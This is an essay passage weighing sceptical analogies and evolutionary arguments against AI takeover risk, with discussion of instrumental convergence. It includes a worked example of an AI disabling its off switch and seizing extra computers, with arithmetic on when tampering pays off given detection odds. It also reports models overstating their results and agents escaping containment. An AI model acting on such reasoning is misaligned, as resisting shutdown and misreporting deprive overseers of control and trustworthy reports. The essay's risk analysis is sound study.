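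Something a little like this happens in AI development. Customers avoid products that misbehave, and a small incident can push a company to fix a fault before it causes a large one. But copper becomes scarce gradually and visibly, while an AI that wanted control would have a reason to hide that goal until it could succeed. People also couldn't learn from a successful takeover. The 1970s example is therefore fairly reassuring if AI systems first misbehave in small and obvious ways, and much less so if they don't.

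It is also one example among many. Scientists and fishermen warned that cod off Newfoundland were being overfished, and the fishery collapsed in 1992. High prices can make that kind of problem worse, since they reward people for catching the last fish. *The Limits to Growth*, the best-known resource forecast of the 1970s, gave a horizon of a hundred years, so nothing that happened by 2000 could have refuted it. Moorhouse needed only one case in which people who couldn't supply the details were still right, and he has one. Showing that alarming forecasts usually fail would require a proper count of past warnings.

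### What keeps dolphins from power

The claim that AI takeover is as improbable as dolphin rule depends on why dolphin rule is improbable. Low intelligence is not the reason. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so biologists often compare an animal's brain with the size they would expect for its body. Human brains are up to seven times the expected size and some dolphins' brains are up to four times, according to *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*. This ratio is a crude measure, and *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy* disputes using it to infer how intelligent killer whales are.

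Dolphins' behaviour is better evidence. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments in which bottlenose dolphins learned artificial languages of gestures or sounds, including their grammar. Dolphins also recognised themselves in mirrors and imitated people, using the tail in place of a leg. In the wild, groups of allied dolphins form alliances with other groups, which is rare outside our own species.

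The review responded to the neuroscientist Paul Manger, who had argued that dolphins' brains grew large to produce heat as the oceans cooled and that there was no good evidence of complex thought in dolphins. Marino and colleagues replied that toothed whales' bodies shrank during that period, although a colder climate usually favours larger bodies. Since a brain that first grew to produce heat could still think, the experiments seem to settle the more important question of whether dolphins are capable of complex thought, even if Manger is right about why their brains grew.

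A few dolphins use tools. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some bottlenose dolphins wear a sponge over the beak while they search the seafloor for hidden fish. *Why Do Dolphins Carry Sponges?* reports that only 11% of adult females there do this, and *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation* counts 54 known sponge users in the eastern gulf.

Jacobs, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural transmission of animal tool use driven by trade-offs*, suggest why so few dolphins use sponges. Dolphins find things by clicking and listening to the echoes, and a sponge over the beak distorts the clicks. Each sponge distorts them differently, so the dolphin has to keep adjusting. Jacobs and colleagues think this is why the skill takes so long to learn, and why it passes from parent to offspring but doesn't spread to other dolphins that spend time with sponge users.

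Hands are the obvious thing dolphins lack. The biologist Susanne Shultz, quoted in the University of Manchester's *Why dolphin culture really is some-fin else*, said dolphins will never match our cities and technology "because they didn't evolve opposable thumbs". The headline of an IBTimes UK report on the same research went further than that remark: *If dolphins had evolved opposable thumbs, they would be ruling the world*. Chimpanzees have opposable thumbs and don't rule the world, so thumbs can't be enough.

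Living in water is another obstacle. Fire doesn't burn there, and without fire there is no smelting, so there are no metal tools, engines or electrical wires. If a few thousand human engineers woke up in dolphin bodies, they would know what a furnace is but have no way to build one. They could perhaps herd and breed fish, and over many centuries they might find a laborious way of working on the shore. Intelligence might eventually make up for the lack of hands, but it is unlikely to do so by 2050.

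Dolphins also don't build much on what earlier dolphins learned. *Whales and dolphins have rich cultures* (Shultz, 2017) reports that the species with larger brains have more learned behaviour and more structured societies. But *The transition from animal to human culture* explains that animal traditions generally don't improve or become more complex, whereas human know-how keeps accumulating.

Humpback whale song may be a partial exception. *When does cultural evolution become cumulative culture?* (Garland, Garrigue and Noad, 2022) uses it as a test case, while noting that the existence of cumulative culture in animals is controversial. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that, over 12 years of recordings, the songs grew more complex for a while and then became simpler again whenever a radically new song replaced the old one. Similar resets every few years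 would keep a human technology from advancing very far.

### How much could dolphins evolve by 2050?

Colbourn's claim that dolphins can't evolve new bodies in time is easy to check roughly. Breeders estimate how much selection will change a trait in one generation with a short formula called the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is the selection differential, the gap between a trait's average among the animals that breed and its average in the whole population. *h*² is the heritability, roughly the share of the trait's variation that parents pass on through their genes. *R* is the response, how far the trait's average moves from one generation to the next.

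Female bottlenose dolphins mature at nearly 8 years old and males at about 10, pregnancy lasts a year, and the animals can live a little past 50, according to *Tursiops truncatus (Common bottlenose dolphin)*. *Whole Genome Sequencing of Chinese White Dolphin* assumes 12 years per generation for a related species. That is probably too short for the bottlenose, since generation length is the average age of all parents, not just first-time ones. A shorter figure favours the dolphins by giving them more generations, and 12 years allows two between 2025 and 2050.

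The other assumptions are also generous. Suppose that some dolphins handle objects better than others, that the heritability of this skill is 0.5, and that only the most skilful fifth of each generation breeds. If the skill follows a bell curve, that fifth is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the animals vary). The response is then

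*R* = 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 standard deviations per generation,

or 1.4 after two generations. The average dolphin in 2050 would handle objects about as well as the top 8% of dolphins do now. It would still have flippers.

A more realistic generation time of about 20 years allows only one round of selection, which would raise the average dolphin only to the level of today's top quarter. Wild dolphins would change far less, because no one is stopping the clumsy ones from breeding. Many of the dolphins alive in 2050 will be animals that are already alive today.

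The equation also describes only small shifts in existing variation. It can't predict when a flipper would become a hand, which would need many new mutations and a very long time. The lineage of dolphins and whales has evolved separately from other mammals for about 55 million years, and their intelligence has not led to technology.

### What would have to be true of dolphins

Natural selection isn't directed at giving dolphins technology. Boudry stresses that dog breeders, by contrast, have a goal. Engineers have a further advantage over breeders because they can change a design directly, without waiting for a useful variation to appear.

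The things that hold dolphins back mostly don't hold AI back:

| | Dolphins | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of acting | Beak, flippers and a few simple tools | Software, machines, and people who do what it asks |
| Industry | No fire, metal or electricity | Runs on industry that people have already built |
| Knowledge | Traditions that rarely improve | Learns from a vast amount of human writing |
| Improvement | Unguided, over generations of 12 years or more | Engineers work on it full time and release new models within months |
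| Numbers | One calf at a time | As many copies as the computers can run |

The comparison would be fair only under conditions in which it would be quite sensible to worry about dolphins. Rich companies would have to be competing to breed cleverer dolphins, with a noticeably better one every few months. Each new dolphin could be copied thousands of times and would have read most of the internet. People would be giving the dolphins access to company accounts and laboratories, and the breeders would admit that they couldn't reliably control what the dolphins wanted.

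One difference does favour the sceptic. Dolphins would manage without us, while AI still depends on people, as Richards and colleagues argued with their analogy of oxygen-producing plants. That dependence is a real obstacle to takeover, at least for now, but the sceptic has to argue for it by discussing chips and electricity, because the dolphin comparison doesn't support it.

Other comparisons support the opposite conclusion. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter*, writes that an intelligence able to marginalise humanity is "as plausible as human evolution itself". Human evolution produced a species that pushed others aside, which shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is to happen again, or when. Anyone who objects that the dolphin comparison is too loose should object to this one too.

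So the claim that AI takeover is as improbable as dolphin takeover fails. AI takeover could still be very unlikely, but the reasons would have to be about AI.

### Clever animals without power

The dolphin comparison is strongest as a counterexample to the idea that intelligence automatically brings power. It works as a counterexample because dolphins are among the most intelligent animals on Earth, yet they can't protect themselves from fishing nets.

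The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument about people in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, he argues, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, then "the physicists are not running the world." Patel thinks Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the government he leads, and that a brilliant schemer without that authority would have much less power.

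But Patel also thinks intelligence matters a great deal for groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, yet Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doubts that a single AI will outwit humanity. Such competition would be slower and less dramatic than most takeover stories, but it would still be a takeover if people eventually lost all say over what those firms did.

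A reader replied to Patel that an AI could have the advantages of a group by running as thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals. The reader added that it might also combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, which one person rarely has together. Both points are plausible, but the reader assumes that the copies would cooperate, and nearly identical copies could share blind spots.

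Early humans are a more useful example than dolphins. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time people had hands, fire and brains like ours but no cities, engines or writing. Intelligence alone evidently wasn't enough for them either. The main changes were that people accumulated knowledge and learned to work together in larger and larger numbers. Present AI systems already learn from that knowledge, so they don't have to collect it themselves.

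The examples of dolphins, physicists and early humans show that an AI's intelligence alone is not enough to support the last premise of the takeover argument, that a misaligned AI could succeed. People who warn about AI also need to explain how it would get money, equipment and cooperation, a step they sometimes skip. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun also used elephants and orangutans as examples of clever animals that don't seek dominance. Those examples concern whether an AI would want power. Dolphins are little evidence on that question, because without hands they couldn't take power even if they wanted it.

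### The whales who weren't worried about apes

A fable that circulates online reverses the comparison. Long ago, a whale warns others about AI, short for Ape Intelligence, because apes are getting cleverer much faster than whales are. A sceptic finds this ridiculous, since apes live on land, are hopeless at imitating whale language and can barely dive, so any whale in trouble could swim down out of reach. The worried whale answers that apes needn't hate whales to harm them, since they might just want to cross the sea or make light. Another whale wonders how making light could hurt anyone, unaware that humans will one day kill whales for lamp oil.

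Humans later killed whales in enormous numbers, partly for lamp oil. The sceptical whale was right about everything apes could do at the time, but it overlooked ships and harpoons because nothing like them existed yet. *A Thinking Ape's Critique of Trans-Simianism* makes a similar joke about an ape who dismisses writing because "words are sounds, not pictures". Both stories are good replies to the claim that AI is safe because of what it can't do today.

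These fables are not evidence that AI will take over, because their writers already knew the outcome. Someone could just as easily write a fable in which humans long ago worry that dogs will rise up against them, and the sceptic in that fable would be right. Whales that could argue as they do in these fables might also have bargained with humans or fought back, and humans might have treated them better.

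A commenter on *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* objects that animals did not create humans. The reply is that people won't, in the relevant sense, create a dangerous AI, because they don't build these systems the way they build ordinary software. But developers can still choose what an AI learns from, test it before release, or decide not to build it, and animals had none of these options with humans.

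Such options help only if people know what to ask for. In *Ant aligned humans*, Conitzer imagines ants trying to get humans to do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, and worries that our concepts may be too limited to guide a superintelligence usefully. Similarly, if whales had been able to write rules for apes, they might have forbidden deep diving without thinking to forbid harpoons.

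A comment under *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* tells another story, about bees. The commenter argues that bees who feared humans would have overestimated the danger, because humans need bees for pollination and so have a reason to look after them. An AI might likewise find people worth keeping. This is a fair reply to the claim that a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, though it depends on people offering something the AI couldn't easily replace. Like the example of the oxygen-producing plants, it is less comforting about takeover, since beekeepers control the hives.

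## Comparisons that say the danger is too far off

People who bring up dolphins usually mean that AI takeover is absurd at any date. Other sceptics make the milder claim that AI might become dangerous one day, but not soon enough for anyone to worry now. They have compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, warp drives, horses that turn into engines, and cloned dinosaurs. These comparisons rest on some mix of three premises:

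1. Very capable AI is a long way off.
2. Improving today's methods will not produce it.
3. Nobody can do anything useful about the danger yet.

One of these premises can be true without the others, though they are easy to confuse. Even if today's methods lead nowhere, someone might find a better method next year. A distant danger may also need work now if the work takes a long time.

### Overpopulation on Mars

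Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu, used the Mars comparison more than once. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from around 2015, he said he doesn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars may be settled and overcrowded in a few hundred years, he explained, but working on that today is "just not productive". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him saying at a March 2016 conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He didn't object to committees studying the subject, but he didn't want to sit on one.

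Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and said he didn't know how to work productively on something so far away.

Overpopulation on Mars would also be slow and visible, like a shortage of copper. The settlers could count their population every year and start building more housing or having fewer children long before a crisis. An AI that hid its aims might give no such warning.

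The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a different objection in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe when they arrive. Ng's line sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. Russell's comparison describes that effort more accurately. But everyone knows that people die without air, while the two sides disagree about whether unprepared people would lose control of a very capable AI.

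### Warp drives and horse breeding

The roboticist Rodney Brooks relies more on the premise about methods. He has likened fear of AI to seeing car engines become more efficient and concluding that warp drives, the faster-than-light engines of science fiction, are coming soon. *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) gives his longer argument. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, let a machine pick out pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is, and Brooks argued that faster computers wouldn't give it that understanding. He gave the example of winged aircraft, which people had built for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does. The engineers did it by working out the mathematics of stalling, and more computing power alone would not have been enough. Brooks concluded that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI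 in "the next few hundred years".

The warp drive is a poor comparison for this argument because it may be physically impossible. Human intelligence is possible, since human brains have it. The aircraft is a much better comparison because engineers took a very long time to build one that could land on a branch, even though birds could already do it.

Brooks supported his timescale with a study of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than non-experts, and both groups tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks took this to mean that nobody knows. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, commented that if nobody knows, Brooks doesn't know that it is centuries away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes this comment in its reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015).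 The reply adds that someone in 1850 who knew about all the failed attempts at flight could reasonably have doubted that aeroplanes would arrive within 60 years, but had no good grounds for saying they were centuries away.

In *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow says he can no more see a path from improvements in machine learning to general AI than from improvements in horse-breeding to "an internal combustion engine", repeating a line from his column of that July. A later version of the comparison uses a mare giving birth to a locomotive.

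Doctorow compares machine learning to a blacksmith's hammer. People understood pistons and expanding gas long before they had car engines, but a smith with a hammer couldn't make parts precise enough. A brilliant smith might produce one working piston after throwing away many bad ones. Reliable engines required casting and machining, and practice with the hammer didn't lead to either. In his view, machine learning finds correlations without understanding causes, and better correlations will never add up to comprehension.

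He is right about horses, but people built engines by other means, and engines replaced most working horses. A horse breeder in 1850 could have been right that breeding would never produce an engine and still been wrong to feel secure. The comparison therefore supports a claim about one method, but it is little help in predicting when another might appear.

Doctorow also treats comprehension, and by the end of his column consciousness, as a requirement for AI to be dangerous. The argument for takeover risk depends on AI being able to plan, persuade and do research well enough, whether or not it comprehends or is conscious.

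### Fences for a Tyrannosaurus

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025) after hearing Yudkowsky spend an interview on what superintelligence would do to people without explaining how anyone would build it. Newport compares this to giving a bioethics conference an hour-long talk about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker thinks anyone is about to clone a dinosaur, and would laugh if the answer was only that genetics is moving fast. Newport wrote that he would "start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks" once somebody convinced him that cloning was close.

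This is mainly a demand for evidence, and a fair one, because someone who wants others to prepare for a technology should be able to say why it might arrive.

A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, replied in the comments with a hypothetical. Tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars to clone a Tyrannosaurus. Optimists expect success in five years and doubters in fifteen, and some founders of the field think the animal could cause human extinction. The researcher argued that people in that world should certainly be giving talks about fences. The researcher also put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at roughly even, and pointed out that people plan 20 years ahead for pensions and bridges without proof of what will happen.

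Another reader wasn't persuaded by the experts' dates because people in the 2010s had also expected self-driving cars to be everywhere by the 2020s. That mistake is a good reason to distrust any particular date, including a late one.

The two cases also differ in a way neither reader mentioned. Zoos already know how to hold large, dangerous animals, and a Tyrannosaurus would hatch small and take years to grow, so Newport could wait until the egg was in the incubator and still build the fence in time. Nobody has a comparable way to contain superintelligence or knows how long it would take to develop one.

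### When to start preparing

Russell's main reply to Ng is that when to start work on a danger depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, governments would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

The rule is simple subtraction:

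slack = years until the danger arrives − years needed to prepare

| Danger arrives in | Preparation takes | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 25 years | 5 years |
| 10 years | 25 years | −15 years |
| 200 years | 250 years | −50 years |

If the technology is 30 years away, people can put off a 25-year job for five years and still finish in time. If it is 10 years away, they are already 15 years late and must work faster, delay the technology or make do with something unfinished. The last row comes from MIRI, which noted that it would be little comfort to learn that general AI is 200 years away if safe general AI is 250 years away, so even Brooks's estimate of centuries wouldn't be enough to show that safety work can wait.

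Nobody knows either number for AI, and uncertainty about the date makes waiting more dangerous than it seems from the average date alone. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive in 10, 30 or 60 years, and preparation takes 25. The average arrival is about 33 years away, which seems to leave eight years to spare. People who start today finish in time in two of the three cases. If they wait eight years, they finish in year 33, which is in time only if the danger takes 60 years to arrive.

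These figures are invented, and a sceptic may well think that preparation would take two years rather than 25. MIRI expects it to take a long time because safety usually lags behind capability. It quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observes that researchers rarely find the security of a new capability interesting until someone has shown it is possible. Companies also tend to underinvest in security because it is an expense that generates no revenue.

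Ng could have replied that early work on an unknown technology may be wasted. Astronomers, by contrast, know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path. Someone working on aviation safety in 1850 might have learned something useful about stable wings, but could hardly have designed air traffic control. A commenter on the forum thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* didn't rule out a surprise breakthrough within 25 years, but still thought safety research was "probably mostly premature".

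Some early work is useful, and MIRI gives cryptography as an example. Researchers began designing codes to resist quantum computers before anyone had one that could break existing codes. They could do so because they already knew from the mathematics what such a machine would be able to do. In 2014 nobody had a comparable description of future AI, so the rejoinder was strong then.

If useful work can't begin yet, it makes sense to save the money for now, but that is little reason to relax. Suppose the danger is 30 years away, the work takes 25 years, and none of it can usefully begin until the last ten. People would be right not to spend the money early, but they would still finish the work 15 years too late.

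### How the premises look in late 2026

The premise that very capable AI is a long way off has held up worst. Progress is usually measured by the time horizon, a metric introduced by the nonprofit evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the horizon on its largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was around an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

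At that pace, a 27-hour horizon would pass 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) within a year and 2,000 hours (about a working year) in 22 months. Newport wrote in 2025 that the best coding models struggled to reliably produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, but that was no longer true a year later.

Two analyses have examined how reliable METR's time horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. On METR's trend, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,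 found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier progress was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the rise since March 2025 falls outside the 3-to-30-minute range.

A harder problem is that METR's tasks mostly have answers a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's trend with what OpenAI measures on its own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's. If both horizons grew at METR's pace, the gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, so the delay could be much longer. Whether horizons on messy work grow as fast as METR's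 matters more here than the size of the gap at any one time.

METR has also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the tests useful. But the staff rated the newest models' designs as borderline, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

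The best test of whether AI can find new methods for itself comes from the research group Epoch AI, and the models did badly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The target was a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method, which seems to have copied older work, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the testers adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by luck, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training scored higher but still fell short.

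Epoch AI tested one invention, so the result can't show how often AI would succeed at others. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating its own research and that progress has been "exceptionally fast".

AI already does part of that research inside the companies. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes AI agents that write code, repair research systems and run experiments while people set the priorities and judge the results. METR tried to measure the effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for more than half of the speed-up. Anthropic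 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR also thought it unlikely that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026).

A sceptic can reasonably use Epoch AI's and Naam's findings to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but those findings don't come close to supporting Ng's timescale of hundreds or thousands of years.

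The premise that nothing useful can be done yet has lost most of its support too. Safety researchers had to imagine the systems they worried about when Ng and Brooks were writing, but now they can test real ones. Epoch AI's testers, for example, caught two models inflating their results. The companies also treat some of the danger as present. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. That was a failure of containment, though, which is less serious than an attempted takeover.

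The premise about methods is harder to judge. Models built by the approach Doctorow compared to hammering now do work that takes a skilled person a day or more. But a smith's pistons could also improve for years before reaching the limit of what hammering can do, and no one could tell from the improvement alone where that limit is.

### What sceptics argue now

Newport still rejects superintelligence in the 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build it, that larger language models won't be nearly enough, and that many key innovations are missing. One reader replied that within the year the leading models had gone from about 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, to solving it completely. Another reader answered that such tests are too self-contained to measure intelligence.

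Rising scores don't fully refute Newport's argument, because he accepts that the models are improving but denies that the improvement leads to superintelligence. An AI that regularly invented important new methods would be much stronger evidence against him, so Epoch AI's test bears on his claim more directly than METR's. If models start passing tests like Epoch AI's, little of his argument will hold up.

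Newport has changed his mind and now wants outsiders to intervene in how AI companies work. He blames the pursuit of superintelligence for the summer's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI had removed restrictions from its agents and contained them poorly. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he and people who fear a takeover want some of the same rules, such as proper containment of experiments.

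The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are more suspicious of the whole subject. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they argue that the hacking incidents were failures of security, and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They may be right about who is to blame, but a company can be wholly responsible for a system it has lost control of, so blame doesn't settle how dangerous the system is.

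In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, disputes the idea of runaway improvement. He imagines a web browser that fetches a page in ten seconds, then one second, then a tenth of a second. It can never fetch the page before someone asks for it, so the improvement has to stop somewhere. AI probably has a limit too, but Kaplan gives no reason to think it is near the human level, and a limit far above that level would not protect people.

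Kaplan's other main objection is that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. He thinks even a superintelligent one would sit waiting for somebody to type something. He points out that OpenAI's agents, once they had broken out, went on with the task they had been given. Longer time horizons can't refute this objection, because a machine could do a year's work unaided and still have no goals of its own.

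## The claim that only evolved creatures seek power

Kaplan doubts that a computer can have goals of its own at all. Other sceptics accept that an AI might pursue goals but deny that power would be one of them, because they think the desire for power comes from evolution. Their argument goes like this:

1. The drive to dominate others is a product of natural selection.
2. People design AI, so natural selection doesn't shape it.
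3. So AI will lack the drive to dominate.

If this is right, an AI could be far cleverer than any human and have no interest in ruling anyone. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as stated. Natural selection also produced flight in birds, yet aeroplanes fly. The argument needs the stronger premise that *only* natural selection can produce the drive for power, or anything else that would lead an AI to seek it.

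### Eagles, jets and elephants

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the best-known version in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from a 2018 book. Jet planes fly better than eagles, he writes, but nobody worries that jets will swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate rivals because they evolved by competing. He argues that a designed AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

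Pinker is right that intelligence and motivation are separate, and people who warn about takeover mostly agree, since they fear a very intelligent system with the wrong goal. His comparison to jets is poor, though, because a jet has no goals and a pilot decides where it goes. AI agents receive a goal and choose the steps themselves. A closer comparison would be an unmanned aircraft told to bring back as much beef as possible by any means. It would endanger cattle even though it had no hunger or hunting instinct.

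Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American that AI never needed a survival instinct because it never had to survive. They point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. They conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Pinker likewise argues that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

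These examples show that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. But elephants and women evolved, so they can't show that only natural selection produces the drive. A female elephant with no wish to rule still looks for food and defends her calf. Boudry, who quotes Pinker's line approvingly, admits in a footnote that women have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals. An AI that resisted interference for similar reasons could be dangerous without any urge to conquer.

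### When selection produces selfishness

Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, make a more careful version of the argument. They start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. These conditions can be met without bodies or genes. AI models vary, companies build on the successful ones and drop the rest, and new models inherit much from old ones. So on Lewontin's definition, natural selection does shape AI, and the second premise above is false.

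Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions, and most dogs are friendly. In the wild, nobody chooses which animals breed. Staying alive and grabbing resources help almost any creature leave descendants, so this "blind" selection tends to produce selfishness. People choose which dogs breed, and they often put down a dog that attacks someone, so aggressive dogs leave fewer descendants.

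Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates. AI qualifies easily, because people decide which models to train, copy and release, and new models such as GPT-5 don't arise from earlier ones competing in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich agree that blind selection could make AI selfish if it had "gone feral", meaning that it copied itself without human supervision, as computer viruses do. They agree that this would be a grave danger. They cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to reproduce. It would be foolish to build such a park, but the example shows that Boudry and Friederich don't think being made of silicon would keep an AI from becoming selfish.

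They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could do the same with AI. Domestication also doesn't remove every old instinct. After thousands of years of breeding, cattle still kick and bellow when someone tries to kill them. Boudry treats this as a remnant of their wild ancestors, which AI doesn't have.

The comparison with breeding is weakest when it comes to what people can observe. Engineers don't fully understand how their models work, but Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders knew nothing of DNA either and still mostly succeeded, though they occasionally produced a poisonous potato variety. Breeders could at least watch their animals, and a dog can't work out that it should hide its bad temper until the breeder has chosen it. A capable AI might work out something similar. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would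 only hide selfish aims if it already had them, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. That is true, but an AI might hide any aim that its developers would remove if they noticed it, whether or not the aim is selfish.

### Power as a means to other ends

The main reply to the argument from evolution is instrumental convergence, the thesis behind the takeover argument's premise about power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

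1. An agent has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve the goal best.
2. For almost any goal, it will achieve more if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps the same goal.
3. So it has a reason to avoid shutdown, gather resources and stop anyone from changing its goal.
4. People can shut it down, withhold resources and retrain it, so it has a reason to gain power over them.

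Nothing here depends on evolution, hatred or ambition. Russell's summary is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

Suppose an archive asks an AI to transcribe as many old letters as possible in 100 days. It can do 10,000 a day, or a million in total. There is a 30% chance that the archive will switch it off after 50 days to save money. If the AI accepts this, it can expect to transcribe

0.7 × 1,000,000 + 0.3 × 500,000 = 850,000 letters.

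If the AI disabled its off switch, it would finish all one million letters. If it also took over a second set of computers, it could finish two million. An AI that cared only about the number of letters would therefore prefer to do both, although it wouldn't value survival or computers for their own sake. The same would be true if it were producing weather forecasts or paperclips instead of letters.

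But the reason to seek power can be outweighed. Suppose the staff might catch the AI tampering with the switch and shut it down before it had transcribed anything. If the chance of this is *p*, the AI can expect (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 letters from tampering, which is more than 850,000 only when *p* is below 15%. The AI might also care about obeying the archivists. If it considered disobedience as bad as losing 200,000 letters, a gain of 150,000 wouldn't make up for that. The risk of getting caught deters AI less as it becomes more capable, so in the long run much depends on what else the AI values.

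Boudry objects in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* that this reasoning relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Animals have goals that persist from one situation to the next. A chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense, and it won't resist if someone unplugs it one move before checkmate. He thinks developers should give AI goals that apply only while it is running and that people can always override.

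Boudry is right that the argument assumes an agent with far-reaching aims. An AI that cared only about the letter in front of it would have no reason to mind a shutdown on day 50. But the chess program is weak evidence about other systems, since it has no information about its plug and can only move pieces. Companies are also trying to build agents to carry out long projects on their own, which seems likely to require longer-term aims.

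Boudry writes of the goals "we encode", but developers can only train a model towards those goals, by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. Boudry suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the AI's reward to zero. Developers could train a model with this rule, but they could only penalise the resistance they noticed.

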